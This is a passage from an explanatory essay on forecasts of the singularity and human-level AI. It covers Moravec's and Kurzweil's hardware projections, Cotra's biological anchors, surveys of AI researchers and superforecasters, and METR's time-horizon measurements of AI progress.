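A thousandfold change in the estimate of the brain's computing power moves the date by about ten doublings, or ten, fifteen or twenty years depending on how fast computing power doubles. The method is therefore less sensitive to errors about the brain than it looks. The rate of growth matters about as much. With Moravec's own estimate of the brain, the date is eighteen years later at the slowest rate than at the fastest.

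Participants in the 1992 workshop that Vinge described disagreed about the brain's computing power by much more than a factor of a thousand. Their estimates of the gap between computers and the brain ranged from three to as many as ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten), a difference of about 23 doublings. Those doublings would take about 23 years at the fastest rate in the table and 46 at the slowest.

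Moravec concluded that cheap enough hardware would arrive in the 2020s. In *Rise of the Robots* he expected machines with the same 100 trillion instructions per second to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, so he allowed roughly a quarter of a century for the software.

### Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045

Ray Kurzweil used the same method but made a higher estimate of the brain's computing power and expected the software sooner. In Edge's *The Singularity*, an interview from the early 2000s, he put the brain at 20 million billion (2 × 10¹⁶) calculations per second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power in about twenty years. In his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, he lowered the estimate to 10¹⁶ and gave the date as "around 2020". He expected brain scanning to lead to a working model of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. By 2029, he expected machines to pass the Turing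 test, meaning that a judge could not tell them from people in conversation.

Kurzweil argues for such early dates on the grounds that the rate of progress is rising, while most people assume it will stay the same. In *The law of accelerating returns*, he calls their assumption the "intuitive linear" view and his own the "historical exponential" view. He considers Moore's law only the latest stage of a longer trend. Relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits each took over when the previous technology ran out of improvements, and he expected a new technology to replace flat silicon chips around 2020.

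The 2045 date comes from a much larger quantity of computing. Kurzweil estimated that all living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second, or 10¹⁶ for each of ten billion people. By the mid-2040s, he thought, $1,000 would buy that much. Spending a trillion dollars in a year would then add a billion times the power of all the human brains alive when he wrote. He expected human capability to change profoundly at that point, but he did not expect anything to become infinite.

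In the June interview *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (Science Friday, 2024), Kurzweil kept both dates but said that human-level AI would probably come before 2029. He based the dates on a graph of how many calculations per second one inflation-adjusted dollar buys, and he called its line "absolutely straight". He said the number had risen from 0.000007 in 1939 to 135 billion. That is about 54 doublings over the 81 years he mentioned, or one every eighteen months.

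If computing power per dollar keeps doubling every eighteen months, it will not reach Kurzweil's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 until about 2083. At 135 billion calculations per second per dollar, $1,000 buys 1.35 × 10¹⁴, which is more than 39 doublings short. Reaching the threshold by 2045 would require a doubling every six and a half months. In 2005 Kurzweil expected the rate of growth to keep rising, which would bring the date forward, but the graph he described in 2024 does not show that increase.

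He also told Science Friday that matching a human took "about a trillion calculations per second", a ten-thousandth of his 2005 figure. He may have meant a trillion per second for each dollar, since his graph would reach that level around 2028. He said this in a short interview, so it is weak evidence that he had changed his estimate.

### Why Kurzweil's singularity is a different event

Vinge expected only a small step from human-level machines to his Singularity. If Kurzweil is right about human-level AI in 2029, Vinge's Singularity should follow soon afterwards, perhaps inside Vinge's own window and well before 2045. The two men's dates for comparable milestones nearly coincide, although Vinge's 2030 and Kurzweil's 2045, which mark different milestones, are fifteen years apart.

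Kurzweil expects people to merge with computers in 2045. He told Science Friday that people will connect their brains to computers in the cloud, so that thoughts arrive without typing and "it'll feel the same". He repeated the idea in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (November 2026), where he called machines that use language "a way of us expanding who we are" but gave no date. Vinge had listed close links between people and computers as one route to the Singularity, but he would count it as reached once the first person was enhanced beyond any ordinary human, while Kurzweil would count it only once such minds vastly outweighed biological ones.

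Vinge and Kurzweil also disagree about what people would notice. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil agrees with a critic that the singularity "is not a discrete event". If people's minds grow along with the machines, they might never reach a point where their understanding fails, and Vinge's claim about unaided humans would apply only to those who chose not to connect their minds to machines.

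### Paul Allen's objection

In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* that Kurzweil's singularity would not arrive by 2045. They accepted that hardware might keep improving, but argued that the singularity would also require much more capable software, because running existing programs faster does not make them smarter.

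AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) lays out Allen's argument. The software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, copying a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Neuroscience advances irregularly, and each discovery tends to reveal a more complicated layer, which Allen called the complexity brake. Copying a brain requires the same understanding, because even a perfect scan does not show how the parts behave. He thought that AI built from scratch was far from the goal and would face the same brake.

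AI Impacts found that Allen had not given enough evidence to settle the matter. Slow progress with much left to do does not show that researchers will miss a particular date unless someone measures both the rate of progress and the work remaining, and nobody had comparable measures of these for brain science or AI.

Kurzweil replied within days in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), complaining that Allen seemed not to have read his book and had cited only an essay from 2001. He argued that software had also improved rapidly, and cited a production-planning problem that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

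He answered the complexity brake by arguing that the brain's design must be far simpler than the brain itself. The design is in the genome, which he says compresses to between 30 and 100 million bytes because so much of it repeats. This limits how much information the design contains, but it is a poor guide to how long people will take to understand the result. A genome acts through the chemistry of growing cells, and even a few lines of computer code can produce behaviour that nobody knows how to analyse.

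Events since 2011 count against both Allen and Kurzweil. AI developers took the route that Allen considered unpromising, training large artificial neural networks on data, and by 2026 those systems were proving theorems that specialists had failed to prove. The developers built them without the detailed understanding of the brain that Kurzweil expected to supply the software. They did not fully understand the networks either, as Anthropic's interpretability team acknowledged in December 2026. Allen was right that hardware alone would not be enough, but he wrongly assumed that people must understand intelligence before they can produce it.

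### Cotra's biological anchors

Training requires far more computing than running the finished system. Moravec recognized part of this in 1998, when he wrote that large computers at a factory would process the training data and copy the results into "myriads of individual robots". But he based his dates on the computing power needed to run a mind.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report on "biological anchors" that estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI. The term means AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. This milestone differs from Vinge's because it depends on economic effects as well as intelligence.

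Cotra first asked how much calculation the training would take with the methods of 2020, and used biology to set the range. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had judged that 10¹⁵ calculations per second would more likely than not be enough to do what a brain does. A thirty-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so a brain at that speed has done about 10²⁴ calculations while growing up and learning. At the other extreme, she estimated that all nervous systems had done about 10⁴¹ calculations over the course of evolution. She gave the lifetime figure a weight of 5% and the evolutionary one 10%.

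Cotra gave four intermediate anchors 75% of the weight between them. Three were based on a neural network that needs about as much computing to run as a brain does, and the fourth on a network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes. The computing needed to train such a network depends on how many examples it needs and how long each one lasts. Training takes relatively little computing if the system can learn from tasks that show success or failure within seconds, but millions of times more if every lesson takes months, as in running a business. Cotra reserved the last 10% for the possibility that all six anchors were too low.

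She then estimated when a developer could pay for it. In her central case, better algorithms halved the computation required every two to three years, and the price of computing halved about every two and a half years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach a billion dollars in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of US output. These assumptions together gave a median date of about 2050.

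Two years later Cotra brought her median forward ten years, to about 2040, and raised her probability for 2036 from 15% to 35%. The anchors hardly changed, and the shift came largely from a new view of which abilities AI would need. She had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough, since it could quickly produce the rest, and that programming tasks give feedback fast enough for training to take little computation.

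Yudkowsky argued against Cotra's approach in 2021, saying that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that we can infer little about how much one needs from how much the other needs. His point is hard to dismiss because the anchors span 17 orders of magnitude, from the computation in a human lifetime to that in evolution, and Cotra had to choose their weights by judgement. Her model was still more informative than a single crossing date because readers could see which assumption changed the answer.

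The largest training runs now far exceed the lowest anchor, the computation in a human lifetime. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ calculations to train in 2020, GPT-4 about 2 × 10²⁵ in 2023, and xAI's Grok 4 about 5 × 10²⁶ in 2025. Training computation therefore grew about 4.4-fold a year. If that rate continued, the largest runs of late 2026 would take around 4 × 10²⁷ calculations, thousands of times a human lifetime's worth but still more than 13 orders of magnitude below evolution's total.

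### Did hardware level off?

Vinge expected that if no Singularity was coming, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because design work could not be automated. The clock speed of desktop processors did level off at almost exactly that time. It rose from about 60 million steps per second in 1993 to 3 billion by 2003, and has not risen much since. But the cause was heat, not a lack of automated design, and manufacturers responded by putting many processors on a chip and designing chips that perform thousands of simple calculations at once.

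Computing continued to get cheaper. The laptop in Moravec's article delivered about 300 million instructions per second for $1,000, and Kurzweil's 2024 figure is more than 400,000 times as high. Computing power per dollar thus doubled about every sixteen months for a quarter of a century, slower than the annual doubling of the late 1990s but far from leveling off.

Part of the gain comes from shortening the numbers that chips process, since AI can work with rough arithmetic. In 2016 Nvidia's leading AI chip performed about 2 × 10¹³ calculations per second on 16-bit numbers. The company designed its Rubin processor, scheduled for 2026, to perform 5 × 10¹⁶ per second on 4-bit numbers, about 2,400 times as many. Improvement is slower when the type of arithmetic stays the same. Epoch AI compared graphics chips from 2006 to 2021 on that basis and found that performance per dollar doubled about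 every two and a half years.

Vinge's sign of failure did not appear, but its absence supports the Singularity less than he implied. Moravec reported that by the 1990s engineers had automated a growing number of design steps and cut the time between new computer generations from two years to less than nine months. They used ordinary design software that nobody would call intelligent. Hardware could have kept improving this way even if Penrose and Searle had been right that machines cannot think.

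### What hardware parity predicted

At the price Kurzweil gave in 2024, the hardware to match a brain costs anything from a few dollars to tens of millions.

| Estimate of the brain's power | Calculations per second | Cost at 135 billion per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1970s, from switching operations | 10¹² | $7 |
| Moravec, 1998, from the retina | 10¹⁴ | $740 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | 10¹⁵ | $7,400 |
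| Kurzweil, 2005, to match what a brain does | 10¹⁶ | $74,000 |
| Kurzweil, 2005, to copy a particular person's brain | 10¹⁹ | $74 million |

Moravec predicted that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁴ calculations per second in the 2020s, and it does, if one of today's low-precision calculations counts as one of his instructions. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy a hundred times as much by about 2020. If computing power per dollar doubles every eighteen months, it will do so in about 2033.

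Human-level AI did not arrive when the fastest supercomputers reached estimated parity with the brain, passing 10¹⁴ calculations per second in 2005 and 10¹⁶ in 2011. Moravec could reply that such machines were too expensive to use for AI research, since he believed that AI improves as researchers get access to faster computers. Hanson questioned this in an exchange published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998). If progress depends on the computer that a typical researcher uses, he asked, why not dismiss most researchers and give the rest supercomputers?

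AI companies later did something close to that, concentrating enormous computing power in a few projects. A company can copy a trained system as often as it likes, so spending hundreds of millions of dollars to train one can make commercial sense, whereas Moravec had thought it wasteful to use a twenty-million-dollar machine to make one artificial person. This spending increased the computing power used in training much faster than falling prices alone would have allowed, and a forecast based on what $1,000 buys could not account for that.

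The curves did point to roughly the right period. Neural networks, an old idea, worked far better once researchers could train them with much more computing power, and the most capable systems appeared in the decade when Moravec had expected cheap hardware. But he expected machines to rival human intelligence only by 2050, and AI was doing original mathematics by 2026. The hardware Kurzweil predicted is more than a decade late, yet his 2029 date for human-level AI no longer looks extreme.

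## What surveys of researchers and forecasters expect

Computing trends show when hardware becomes cheap, but predicting when human-level AI will arrive also requires a guess about software. Surveys collect such guesses from people who build AI or have forecast other events well. Respondents can use everything they know, but the median answer does not show how any of them reached their own.

Polls of this kind are older than Vinge's prediction. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take to build computers with adult human intelligence, and the most common answer was more than fifty years. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI research, 41% of the 123 voters thought machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought they never would. *Future Progress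 in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reprints both results alongside its own larger survey.

### The main surveys

In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom invited 549 people to estimate when there would be a 50% chance of machines that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They invited participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI, a loose term for AI about as capable as people at most tasks), members of the Greek AI association, and 100 highly cited AI researchers.

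AI Impacts set a higher bar, asking researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", assuming that science continues without major disruption. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares the surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023. The website AI Digest asked online volunteers the same question between November 2024 and January 2025.

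According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. It also surveys superforecasters, most of whom earned that title by finishing in the top 2% of a US government forecasting tournament. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's spring 2026 forecasts about a commercially available AI that outperforms about nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI must do this on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

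Anyone can enter a forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and change it later. Its question on general AI has four conditions, including a robotics test.

| Asked | Who answered | Response rate | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2013 | 170 people from four expert groups | 31% | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| 2016 | 352 authors at two AI conferences | 21% | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
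| 2022 | 738 authors at two AI conferences | 17% | The same | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 authors at six AI conferences and journals | 15% | The same | 2047 |
| 2024–2025 | 421 online volunteers | None | The same | 2030 |
| April–May 2026 | Expert panel | Standing panel | Non-physical work, better than nine in ten professionals | 2050, if before 2100 |
| April–May 2026 | Superforecasters | Standing panel | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
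| 2026 | About 1,900 Metaculus forecasters | None | A general AI system meeting four conditions | November 2030 |

The expert panel's date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, so its overall forecast is later than 2050. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century, which makes the overall chance by 2050 about 40%. Using the panel's other figures, which make the same assumption (a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065), the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. These calculations treat the medians as if one person had given them all. The panelists were also predicting when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after a suitable system appears.

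The Metaculus date is about two decades earlier than the panel's. Meeting four fixed conditions is probably easier than outperforming most professionals in every office job, and people who choose to forecast AI on a website may already expect faster progress. Some specialists expect an important milestone even sooner. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all predict a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

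The 2023 survey is now mainly of historical interest. Its respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem, but AI had done the mathematical work by 2026. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024. Grace wrote in July 2025 that the results "should be out soon", in reply to a question from AlexChalk (2025) in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*. But when Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field for the research organisation RAND early in 2026, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the 2023 survey was still the latest large one they could cite.

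### How wording moves the date

Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about occupations instead of tasks. These respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2116 machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, which is 69 years later than the 50% date for every task.

The two milestones should be close together, because a machine that can do every task in an occupation can do that occupation. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to the need for businesses to deploy the machines. But both versions of the question told respondents to consider only feasibility, not adoption, so deployment should not account for the gap.

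Grace and colleagues do not know why the forecasts for all tasks and all occupations differed by more than sixty years in all three surveys, but the order of the questions may explain part of the gap. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. This may have drawn their attention to the hardest cases. The question about tasks did not follow a similar series of questions, and it alone included the assumption that science would continue undisturbed.

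Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. Half the respondents received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and gave a year for each. The others received three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and gave a probability for each. In 2023 the first group's forecast reached a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence after 17 years (2040), and the second group's after 34 years (2057). The survey's headline date of 2047 combines the two.

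Researchers in the same survey estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. Extending those rates gives a median of 19 more years to reach human-level performance, or 2042. This date is close to the answer about tasks and 74 years earlier than the answer about occupations. The calculation assumes a constant rate, although 60% of respondents said progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there.

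Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that combining many answers into one date requires further choices. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. Their date of 2047 is the year when the average probability reaches 50%, which can differ from the median respondent's date. Müller and Bostrom reported the median respondent's date, 2040. The mean was 2081 because the form allowed any year up to 5000 and a few people chose very late ones.

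Readers can also mistake what a forecast is about. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panelists to predict what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that events most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average expert answered 23%. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch post, the institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress and corrected the wording after readers objected. The two numbers can differ because panelists may interpret the same events differently. If a quarter of them always see rapid progress and the rest never do, the share is 25% whatever happens.

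### From human-level machines to superintelligence

Vinge expected smarter machines to follow soon after human-level ones, and several surveys have asked how long this would take. Respondents supposed that human-level machine intelligence, as their survey defined it, already existed, and estimated the chance of a further development within two years and within thirty.

| Further development | Who answered | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
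|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions | All four groups, 2012–2013 | 10% | 75% |
| The same | AGI conference participants | 15% | 90% |
| The same | Highly cited AI researchers | 5% | 50% |
| AI vastly better than humans at all professions | AI authors, 2016 | 10% | 50% |
| The same | AI authors, 2022 and 2023 | 10% | 60% |
| Dramatically faster technological progress worldwide | AI authors, 2016, 2022 and 2023 | 20% | 80% |

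Most respondents therefore expected a wait of many years. If the 2023 figures for superintelligence rise in a straight line between two years and thirty, the chance reaches 50% after about 24 years. Adding that to 2047 gives the early 2070s. This estimate is rough because different people answered the two questions, and it is late for Vinge's event because that event has a lower threshold.

AI Impacts also asked respondents about the argument for an intelligence explosion, which holds that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast in less than five years. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median respondent gave this argument a roughly even chance (41–60%) of being broadly correct. The forecast date for human-level machine intelligence moved by 14 years over that period, but views about what would follow it hardly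 changed.

Metaculus forecasters expect much less delay. In 2026 their median date for the first "weakly general" AI system, an easier milestone than general AI, was September 2027, and they expected superintelligence 28 months after that. Adding the two gives about January 2030, which is inside Vinge's window. But only 357 people forecast the interval, against about 1,800 for the starting date, and the medians for two periods don't generally add up to the median for the total. The middle half of the interval forecasts ran from about eight months to almost ten years.

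The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how AI would rank in 2040 on a ten-level scale of technological importance devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Vinge similarly compared the singularity to the rise of human life. The experts gave level 10 an average probability of 11%, and the superforecasters gave it 8.5%. Both groups thought AI was most likely to be about as important as electricity. These figures concern AI's effect on society, which could lag behind the creation of a greater-than-human mind.

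The panel's expectations have risen since it first answered this question in the summer of 2025. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

### What specialists expect from automated AI research

Interviews are useful for finding out the reasons behind researchers' forecasts, which a survey answer such as "even chance" doesn't include. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, published in March 2026, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were at universities, and the rest came from other businesses and nonprofits.

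Seventeen of the 25 interviewees described much the same path, in which AI systems first become very good at programming, then carry out parts of a research project under human direction, and finally run whole projects. Beyond that point their predictions diverged. Researchers from the leading companies took explosive growth more seriously than the academics did, and the interviewees disagreed about when automation would happen. One company researcher, who agreed with Vinge about the limit of prediction, said that "though it is mocked, the term singularity is good" and thought of it as an event horizon.

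Of the 20 people who gave a clear view on whether companies would release systems capable of AI research, half expected companies to keep them internal and a fifth expected a public release. The most common reason given for keeping them internal was that a release would help competitors. Another was that computing power is scarce, so a company that sells access to its best system has less left for its own research. A reason to release them is that companies need revenue to satisfy investors.

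Twenty of the 25 participants named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Their concern may not be typical, since Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and many of those who accepted were recruited through their work on self-improving AI or through personal connections. The split between companies and universities is hard to interpret. Company researchers see unreleased systems, but they also chose employers that are trying to build such systems, and they have a financial interest in believing those employers will succeed.

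In August 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published a pilot study called *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*. For the study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight people with experience forecasting AI and ten superforecasters to estimate the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029.

METR defined the speed of progress by growth in "effective compute", which accounts for both computing power and better algorithms. If a developer uses twice as much computing power and the algorithms need half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold. Progress would count as three times as fast if any two-year period before 2029 brought as much growth in effective compute as the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

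The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%. Supposing that AI had beaten human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects barely changed the experts' median, which moved to 20.5%, but raised the superforecasters' to 18%. Good results on day-long research tasks would have changed little, since many forecasters already expected them by 2027. Results from month-long projects, which people can measure, would therefore settle most of this disagreement.

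The disagreement about consequences was much larger. METR asked about four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when both groups assumed that progress had become ten times as fast. The experts mostly took such acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived and would transform the physical world. Many superforecasters expected technical obstacles and human intervention to prevent that.

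METR calls the results only suggestive, because there were 18 participants and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude. The results still help explain how people can agree about AI research but disagree about the Singularity. Someone can expect AI to greatly speed up its own development and still expect the rest of the world to continue much as before.

### Who answers and what they know

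In 2023 only 15% of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted took part, which is fairly normal for a survey of that size. If people with strong views about advanced AI were more likely to answer, the median would be wrong by an unknown amount. To reduce this risk, Grace and colleagues paid participants and revealed little about the subject beforehand. They found that most groups responded at similar rates. This is reassuring, but people in the same group can hold different opinions, so the 85% who didn't take part may still have different views from those who did.

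The effect of who replies is easier to see in Müller and Bostrom's results. Of the participants in the AGI conferences, 65% replied, compared with 10% of the Greek association. The AGI participants therefore made up a fifth of the people invited but more than two fifths of the replies. They also expected human-level machines soonest, with a median of 2040, the same as the overall result. The medians of the other three groups were 2048 or 2050.

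Self-selection probably matters even more in an open survey. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) analyses the answers of 421 volunteers. Half of them expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030, whereas the AI Impacts date from a year earlier was 2047. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Three quarters put the chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, above 10%. People already worried about advanced AI were presumably more likely to find the survey and complete it.

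A larger sample would not make the respondents better qualified to predict the date. AI researchers know how current systems work, but the date also depends on investment, chip production and politics. Only 7.6% of the respondents in 2023 said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. Superforecasters have a proven record, but on geopolitical questions that were resolved soon enough to score. No one has shown that their skill extends to forecasts over decades or to unprecedented events.

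Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that both groups did badly on recent short-term questions, mostly expecting too little progress. In late 2025, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* expected the best score on a hard programming test to reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached it soon after the survey closed. Errors like this make the panel's 2050 forecast look too late, though a programming test is weak evidence of how long AI will take to master every other kind of office work.

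Public policy could delay the singularity. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers in 2023 what speed of progress would make them most optimistic, 35% chose a slower one and 39% a faster one. The questions differ, so this is weak evidence that researchers have changed their minds. If governments do restrict research, respondents who assumed it would continue without interruption will have given dates that are too early.

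The medians have not been stable. Between 2016 and 2022, the AI Impacts date for human-level machine intelligence moved by one year. In the fourteen months before the 2023 survey, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT, it moved thirteen years earlier. The 2023 survey covered more conferences, but this does not explain the change, because respondents from the two conferences surveyed in 2022 gave much the same answers as those from the new ones. The change is not a reason to expect another thirteen-year shift in the next survey, because forecasters who can foresee moving their date earlier already have a reason to move it now.

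Metaculus's median forecast for the arrival of general AI has moved both earlier and later. It was about fifty years away in 2020, and Grace and colleagues report that it was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* gives it as 2033 in February 2026, after which it moved earlier again, to November 2030.

Müller and Bostrom remarked that predictions about AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, no matter when they are made. The 2023 survey and the 2026 expert panel fit this pattern, with dates 24 years away, but the 2016 and 2022 surveys gave 45 and 38 years. Before Vinge gave his range of dates, Charles Platt had already complained about predicted dates that recede as the years pass. Over six years on Metaculus, however, the expected wait fell from about 50 years to about four.

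## Measurements of how fast AI is advancing and speeding its own research

Forecasters moved their dates earlier as AI systems improved, so measurements of those systems are more direct evidence than the forecasts. These measurements cover how fast AI is advancing and how much of that advance comes from AI systems speeding up their own development, the loop that Good described in 1965.

### Time horizons

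AI systems master one test after another, which makes scores hard to compare across years. METR measures tasks by how long they take a skilled human, a scale readers can understand without knowing the tests. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on software engineering and AI research tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that it completes with a 50% success rate.

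The length of a task is normally the average time of the people who completed it. METR then fits a curve that relates a model's success to the logarithm of that time. The probability that the model completes a task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the model's horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half.

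The curve relating success rate to task length is shallow. According to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 14-hour tasks half the time (its horizon) and one-hour tasks 80% of the time. Those two points give a slope, β, of about 0.53. The same curve implies that the model would complete a third of tasks four times as long as its horizon, but would reach 90% reliability only on tasks of about 13 minutes. A long horizon therefore does not mean that the model can be relied on to finish long tasks.

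In the original data, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the revision of January 2026, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but the estimate for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the estimate for those released since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

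Part of that change came from the choice of tasks. The new set lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. This made the measured trend steeper even though the models were the same. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

The table gives METR's estimates on the revised tasks, with the value for Opus 4.6 from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

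| Model | Released | Time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
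| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The horizon grew twelvefold in just under a year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, doubling about every 97 days. The interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, so the doubling time could be anywhere from 57 to 144 days.

Two re-analyses tested how reliable these numbers are. METR's published method ignores failed human attempts and treats each task's length as exactly known. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, dropped both assumptions, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. It remains untested whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks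 look shorter than they are and could make the doubling time wrong too.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that equal multiples of human time are not equal steps in difficulty for an AI. Between two minutes and thirty, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models moved through this easier range between GPT-4 and early 2025, so the trend overstates their progress in those years. But the twelvefold rise in time horizons since then happened entirely above thirty minutes, where difficulty increases fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time.

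### Why the test is running out of tasks

In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative, but she did not take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally, because the model could already do nearly everything in the test.

A horizon is the task length at which a model fails half the time, and METR needs many failures to estimate it. When a model fails at only a few tasks, one more success can change the estimate by many hours. The problem got worse with Anthropic's next major model, Claude Mythos Preview. Todd reports a horizon of about 40 hours for it, estimated from its scores on other tests, but the longest task in METR's set takes 30 hours.

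Longer tasks are expensive to time, because timing a month-long task means paying an expert for a month of work, and paying several experts to get a reliable average. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by METR on 20 November 2026, presents a replacement task set. It adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old set, and some that are more open-ended. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially. So the trend continued, although saturation of the old set hid it for most of 2026.

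### Straight lines and hyperbolas

If AI were already speeding up its own development, progress should be accelerating. A time horizon that doubles at a steady rate forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and acceleration would bend that line upwards.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked for acceleration in four measures: the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual programming problems, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 tests. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a single straight line, the slowest, to a hyperbola, *y* = *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*), which goes to infinity at the date *t*₀.

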